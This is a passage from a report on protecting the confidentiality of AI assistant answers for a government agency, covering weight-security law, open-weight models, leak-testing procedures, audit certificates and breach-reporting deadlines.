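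These checks can conflict with a customer's privacy because they depend on a log of every prompt and answer. An agency with a zero-retention agreement should ask whether the provider keeps such a log, where the checks run and when the text is deleted. The checks can also help customers by revealing faults or a substituted model. Rinberg and colleagues cite related work that could detect within 300 tokens, the length of an average answer in the agency's case, that a model had been compressed to 4 bits.

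### What the law requires

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to secure them, while California and New York mainly require developers to publish their practices and follow them.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Duty to secure weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | An "adequate" level of protection | Not protected separately |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary | Specific safeguards for companies that sign | Limits on output as a way to protect weights |
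| California's SB 53 | Binding | No minimum; developers publish their practices and follow them | Not protected |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Not protected |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Rescinded | None now | Not covered |

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

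The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the code of practice gives developers a more detailed way to show they comply. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly SL3. They must also encrypt stored weights, restrict access to them and harden the software that can reach them. The code suggests output rate limiting to harden this software. Rate limiting also helps protect answers, but the code doesn't require developers to keep one customer's answers from another. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example of a company framework based mainly on this chapter.

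SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. A developer that promised two-person approval and then skipped it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers may redact details to protect their security. A developer that promised only modest security could still comply, so compliance doesn't show a customer that the security is good enough.

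New York amended the RAISE Act to resemble California's law more closely. The original bill would have required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place against critical harm, which is a stronger duty than publishing a framework and following it. Section 1513 of the US defence act covers the weights of AI that the Pentagon buys.

A US export rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule would have restricted where weights could be sent, but would not have protected a model's answers to a customer from unauthorised readers.

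### Open-weight models

A developer who publishes a model's weights no longer has a secret file to protect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that the developer also loses control of the model. The EU code therefore stops requiring developers to secure a model once anyone can download its weights. It also exempts models that are less capable than one already available for download.

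The answers still need the same protection, because a summary of a disciplinary letter is just as private whichever model wrote it. If the agency ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the model company would no longer hold three million of the agency's answers. But the agency would have to manage the permissions, logs and deletion itself, and its own administrators could read answers without authorisation.

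Public weights can also make leaked data easier to interpret. The LeftoverLocals attack, for example, depended on the victim's model having public weights. Someone who stole a key-value cache could run guesses through a public copy of the model and compare the results with the stolen cache. An agency that uses an open-weight model therefore has a particular reason to protect its caches.

The agency should also check that its copy of the weights is genuine by comparing the file's fingerprint with the one the developer published. An intruder could replace the file with a version trained to leak information. If the agency fine-tunes the model on its own documents, it needs to keep the new weights secret.

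## Testing the protections and reporting a breach

NEAR AI's protected machines worked as designed, but an attacker still got in through a function that had no password. The fictional agency would not have found that fault by reading its contractor's description of the safeguards. It has to test the safeguards or hire an assessor to do so, and it needs a plan for reporting a leak.

### An assessor's procedure

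An assessor starts by setting the boundary, the list of systems that the assessment covers. For the agency's assistant, the list should include employees' browsers, the contractor's application and search index, the model company's servers, and any outside service that receives part of a question. Contractors may prefer a smaller boundary because it costs less to assess. But a boundary that stopped at the contractor's servers would leave out the model company's log of three million answers.

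Next, the assessor lists the copies of outputs inside the boundary. A diagram helps, but tracing a real answer is more reliable. As in the deletion test, the assessor can get the model to include an unusual phrase in an answer, then have each system's operator search for it a day later. This can reveal copies missing from the diagram, such as one in an error-tracking tool that saves whole requests.

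The assessor then links each requirement to the control meant to satisfy it and chooses evidence that would show whether the control works. A test on the live system is better evidence than a written policy, which shows only what somebody intended, or a screenshot of a setting, which shows what the software is supposed to do.

| Requirement | Evidence that satisfies it | Common false assurance |
|---|---|---|
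| Only the employee who asked can open a saved chat | The server refuses requests for that chat from other accounts | The login page works |
| The assistant respects file permissions | Permitted accounts can find a planted record and others cannot | The assistant politely declines to discuss the file, which it may already have read |
| Provider's staff open answers only for a logged reason | A test access appears in the log that the agency sees | Staff have signed confidentiality agreements |
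| Deleted chats are gone | A search of a restored backup finds nothing | The chat has disappeared from the screen |
| Nobody can copy answers in bulk unnoticed | Simulated copying from many accounts raises an alarm | Each account has a daily limit |

Finally, the assessor runs the tests and records what remains exposed. For example, the assessor might record that two of the model company's administrators can read 30 days of answers, that the agency would see each access within a day, and that a named official accepted this risk until 1 June. This is much more useful than writing "Residual risk: low", which nobody could check later.

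The contract determines how much an assessor can demand. GSA's March draft entitled the government to "existing commercial documentation" showing compliance, so a contractor could hand over last year's audit report without running a new test. The draft also let the government run its own automated assessments of the AI system "as deployed and configured for government users". Will reports that the final clause still lets the government assess "the LLM" for bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Confidentiality could be one of those factors, but a contractor might argue that the clause covers only the model and not the web software around it, where the ChatGPT fault of March 2023 occurred. The agency should get written permission to test both.

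### Tests for each kind of unauthorised reader

Outsiders are the easiest attackers for an assessor to imitate. Without logging in, the assessor tries to open shared links, expired links, the addresses of downloaded files and any storage the contractor has on the public internet. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database this way within minutes.

To test whether one account can read another's conversations, including those of a different customer, the assessor signs in to a test account and requests another account's conversations by their identifiers. The assessor repeats this with every function that can return an answer, including search, export and file download. With four test accounts (an employee, a colleague, an administrator and a user at a different customer), there are 12 pairs of requester and owner. Testing eight functions would take 96 requests, which a program could repeat after every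 software update. Some requests should succeed, such as an administrator's authorised export, so the assessor has to write down the correct result for each one beforehand.

To check the provider's staff, the assessor takes the list of people with access from the systems and compares it with current job records. This finds former employees whose accounts still work. The assessor then picks recorded accesses at random and asks the reason for each. A log can be incomplete, so an administrator should open a test chat while the assessor watches, and the agency should check that the access appears in its own view of the log.

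To test whether employees can use the assistant to see files outside their job, the assessor should plant a marker record, an invented fact that only certain people should be able to find. The assessor could put a letter in the HR conduct team's folder about a nonexistent employee with an unusual name and a 13-day suspension, then use a payroll clerk's account to ask the assistant about suspensions. The specific number of days helps the assessor recognise a leak if the assistant leaves out the name. A member of the conduct team should ask first, to confirm that the assistant can find the letter. Otherwise, the clerk's account may fail to retrieve it only because the search index never included it. HR also needs to know that the letter is fake, so that nobody acts on it.

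To simulate bulk copying, the assessor might collect 2,000 answers in a day from one test account, then the same number from 200 accounts, ten from each. A limit on each account would catch only the first attempt. The assessor should record how many answers they collected before somebody intervened. The model company should agree to this test in advance, because it looks like the distillation campaigns that providers now block.

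### What 3,000 clean tests prove

A missing ownership check usually shows up on every request, so one request is enough to find it. Other faults appear only occasionally, such as when two requests arrive at the same moment. The assessor needs to run many tests for these and analyse the results statistically.

Suppose the assessor picks 3,000 questions at random from the kinds that employees ask, sends them from randomly chosen accounts, and finds no leaked markers. If each answer has a probability p of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent tests is:

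(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper bound is the leak rate, p, at which the chance of finding no leaks falls to 5 per cent. For 3,000 tests, it is about 0.1 per cent. If the true leak rate were any higher, the assessor would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a leak. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day this still allows |
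|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The last column assumes the agency's 100,000 answers a day. The number of leaks could well be zero, but 3,000 clean tests cannot distinguish zero from 100. At six seconds an answer, 3,000 tests run one at a time would take five hours, and 300,000 would take about three weeks. Running many at once would be quicker and more likely to trigger faults that depend on heavy traffic.

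The bound is too low if the tests aren't independent. If the fault affects only some pairs of accounts and the assessor tests 30 pairs 100 times each, the assessor learns little more than by testing each pair once, and the bound would be nearly 10 per cent of pairs. The bound also assumes that the assessor's search detects every leak. If it detects only 80 per cent of them, because the model paraphrases the rest, the bound rises to 0.125 per cent, or 125 leaks a day.

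If the assessor finds a leak, the contractor should fix the cause and the count should restart from zero. Accepting a rate of one leak in 3,000 would mean accepting about 33 leaks a day.

The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, because they don't choose questions at random. Suppose one odd sequence of clicks reveals a colleague's chat, and ordinary users perform it once in ten million requests. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, and ordinary use would cause a leak about once every 100 days. But someone who discovered the sequence could repeat it at will. Persistence also helps an attacker, as Google DeepMind's tests of prompt injection showed.

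The agency should therefore pay skilled testers to attack the assistant, and report the result along with how much effort they made. For example, it could report that two testers with ordinary accounts did not get another employee's answer in ten working days. A percentage would suggest more precision than the result has.

Any result also goes out of date when the software changes. According to Will, the final GSA clause gives contractors seven calendar days to report material changes that weaken safety guardrails or output quality. Pullin and colleagues note that the June draft also required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced a model or service provider. An update to the session software might trigger neither notice, even though it could mix up users' answers. The agency should ask for notice of those updates too, and repeat the cross-account tests after each one.

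### What certificates and audit reports cover

Vendors often answer security questions with a certificate or an auditor's report. These can save an agency a lot of work, but they examine different things, and a company can have all of them even if nobody has tested whether its assistant leaks information.

TS 104 216, ETSI's method for assessing conformity with EN 304 223, was still in development when Wired-Gov reported on the standard's publication. A vendor that claims to have passed an assessment should therefore be able to name the version of the method its assessor used. This assessment is the most specific to AI of the four discussed here, but it has the same gaps as the standard. For example, an assessor can't check whether old answers are deleted on time if the standard sets no deadline.

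Assessments against SP 800-53 go into the most detail about individual controls. NIST's companion volume, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into statements that an assessor can judge by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the system. For access enforcement, the assessor might confirm that a payroll clerk can't open the disciplinary folder. That test would miss a leak through the AI assistant unless someone also asked the assistant what was in the folder.

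ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses safeguards and reviews them regularly. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. The company decides which parts of its business to include, and can leave out safeguards from the standard's list if it gives a reason. A buyer should ask for the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the safeguards the company chose and those it left out. A certificate that covers only the head office's IT department is not evidence that the model servers are secure.

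A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls. Type 1 covers their design on a given date. Type 2 is much better evidence because it also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Every report covers security, but the company can choose whether to include confidentiality and privacy. It can also leave out its suppliers' controls, so a contractor's report may include little about the model company. The report doesn't cover an export function added to the assistant after the period ended.

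The agency should read an audit report's exceptions before its summary. An auditor can give a favourable overall opinion and still report that, for example, two of 25 departed employees sampled kept their access for a month.

### When to report a breach

| Deadline | Rule | Who must do what |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of identifying an incident | FedRAMP procedures | An authorised cloud provider alerts affected agencies and CISA |
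| Without undue delay | GDPR, Article 33 | A processor tells the controller |
| Within 24 hours of awareness | EU's NIS2 Directive | A covered organisation warns the national authority of a significant incident |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | GSA's March and June drafts | The contractor reports to CISA and the contracting officer |
| Within 72 hours | Final GSA clause | The contractor tells the contracting officer of a material violation |
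| Within 72 hours of awareness | GDPR, Article 33 | The controller tells the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Without undue delay | GDPR, Article 34 | The controller tells the people concerned if the risk to them is high |
| Every day until resolved | GSA's drafts | The contractor sends a status update |
| One month after the full notification | NIS2 Directive | The organisation sends a final report |
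| For at least 90 days | GSA's drafts | The contractor keeps logs and other evidence |

The GSA drafts are not binding, so a contractor should check the incident terms in its own contract. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the 72-hour notice requirement in the final text applies only if there is a material violation of the clause. A leak could result from such a violation. Giving notice early is safer, because a contractor that spends three days deciding whether the leak did may miss the deadline.

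The drafts' timetable is still a good model for a contract without one. Under the March version, the reporting period began with a "confirmed or suspected" incident and included weekends. The notice had to describe the incident's nature and scope, the data it might affect, the steps already taken, a timeline for resolving it, and measures to prevent another. The contractor had to provide only what it knew at the time, so an incomplete investigation did not justify a late notice. FedRAMP's procedures took priority over the contract if the two conflicted.

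The GDPR also lets an organisation send details in stages, but its reporting period starts a little later. European regulators treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, which allows a short investigation first. The organisation must record every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notices to authorities only for high-risk breaches, so an organisation should check the current text before writing its plan.

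Whether an accidental leak counts as an incident depends on the definition. The March draft used the one in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which covers any event that jeopardises confidentiality without lawful authority, so a software bug can qualify even without an attacker. The standard defence clause, 252.204-7012, also sets a 72-hour deadline, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines a cyber incident there as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise a system or its information. A contractor could argue that a bug isn't an action, but that would be a weak argument if a soldier's medical details had been shown to the wrong person.

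### One user sees another's answer

Suppose the contractor installs an update before work on Tuesday. At 4 p.m. that day, an employee opens the assistant and sees a summary of a colleague's medical file. The employee can report this without first deciding whether it is a breach, because the March draft required a way for the government to raise concerns "without requiring incident classification". The contractor suspects that the update is mixing up replies. Under the drafts, its notice is due by 4 p.m. on Friday.

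The contractor should block access to the assistant at once but leave the servers running. Restarting them might fix the fault, but it would erase the memory that shows what happened. Engineers should first copy the temporary session store, because its contents may expire within minutes. They should then save the request logs, the settings and the exact software version, and pause automatic deletion. The model company has to pause deletion too, or its 30-day log would be deleted well before the 90 days are up. These copies contain confidential answers, so only a few named investigators should be able to open them.

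If the contract ends during those 90 days, the contractor's duty to keep these logs conflicts with its duty to delete government data. The March draft required the contractor to delete the logs too, "unless otherwise directed in writing by the Government", so the contractor should ask for that written direction immediately.

On Tuesday evening, the contractor should tell the agency's security team, the contracting officer and the model company. It should file the CISA form as soon as it can describe the fault, even if it doesn't yet know how many people were affected. Any other customers using the same update also need a warning, and their contracts may set different deadlines. Someone should ask the employee who saw the summary whether they copied or forwarded it, and have them delete any copy once the investigators have what they need. The agency should tell the colleague about it promptly.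 If the agency were European, Article 34 would probably require this because medical details are so sensitive.

The hardest question is how many of the 100,000 answers the assistant gave on Tuesday went to the wrong account. If the logs record both the owner of each answer and the account that received it, the contractor can count the mismatches in minutes and identify everyone affected. If they record only who asked, the contractor knows only that the number is between one and 100,000.

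The agency could try to estimate how many of Tuesday's 100,000 answers went to the wrong account by reproducing the fault on a test system. If two of 3,000 test answers went to the wrong account, the best estimate for Tuesday would be about 67, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 8 to 240. But the test traffic might differ from Tuesday's, and the estimate wouldn't identify anyone. The agency would have to choose between warning all 10,000 employees, most of them unnecessarily, and leaving some people unaware that a colleague had read about them. The people described in the answers might not be employees, and finding them could mean searching all the answers, which would expose confidential text to more readers.

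Contractors don't control every log. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), submitted for companies that sell to the government, argues that a contractor that only uses or integrates a model may be unable to make its provider comply with duties such as audit logging. It asks GSA to protect contractors from liability when a provider refuses to cooperate. The objection is fair for records kept inside the model company, such as which of its engineers opened an answer. It is much weaker for records of answers delivered to employees, because every answer passes through the contractor's own server first.

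Adding the recipient's 16-byte account number to each record would take up 1.6 megabytes a day. The software must read the owner from the stored answer and the recipient from the signed-in session. If it copies one into the other, the two will always match, even when the wrong person is reading the answer.
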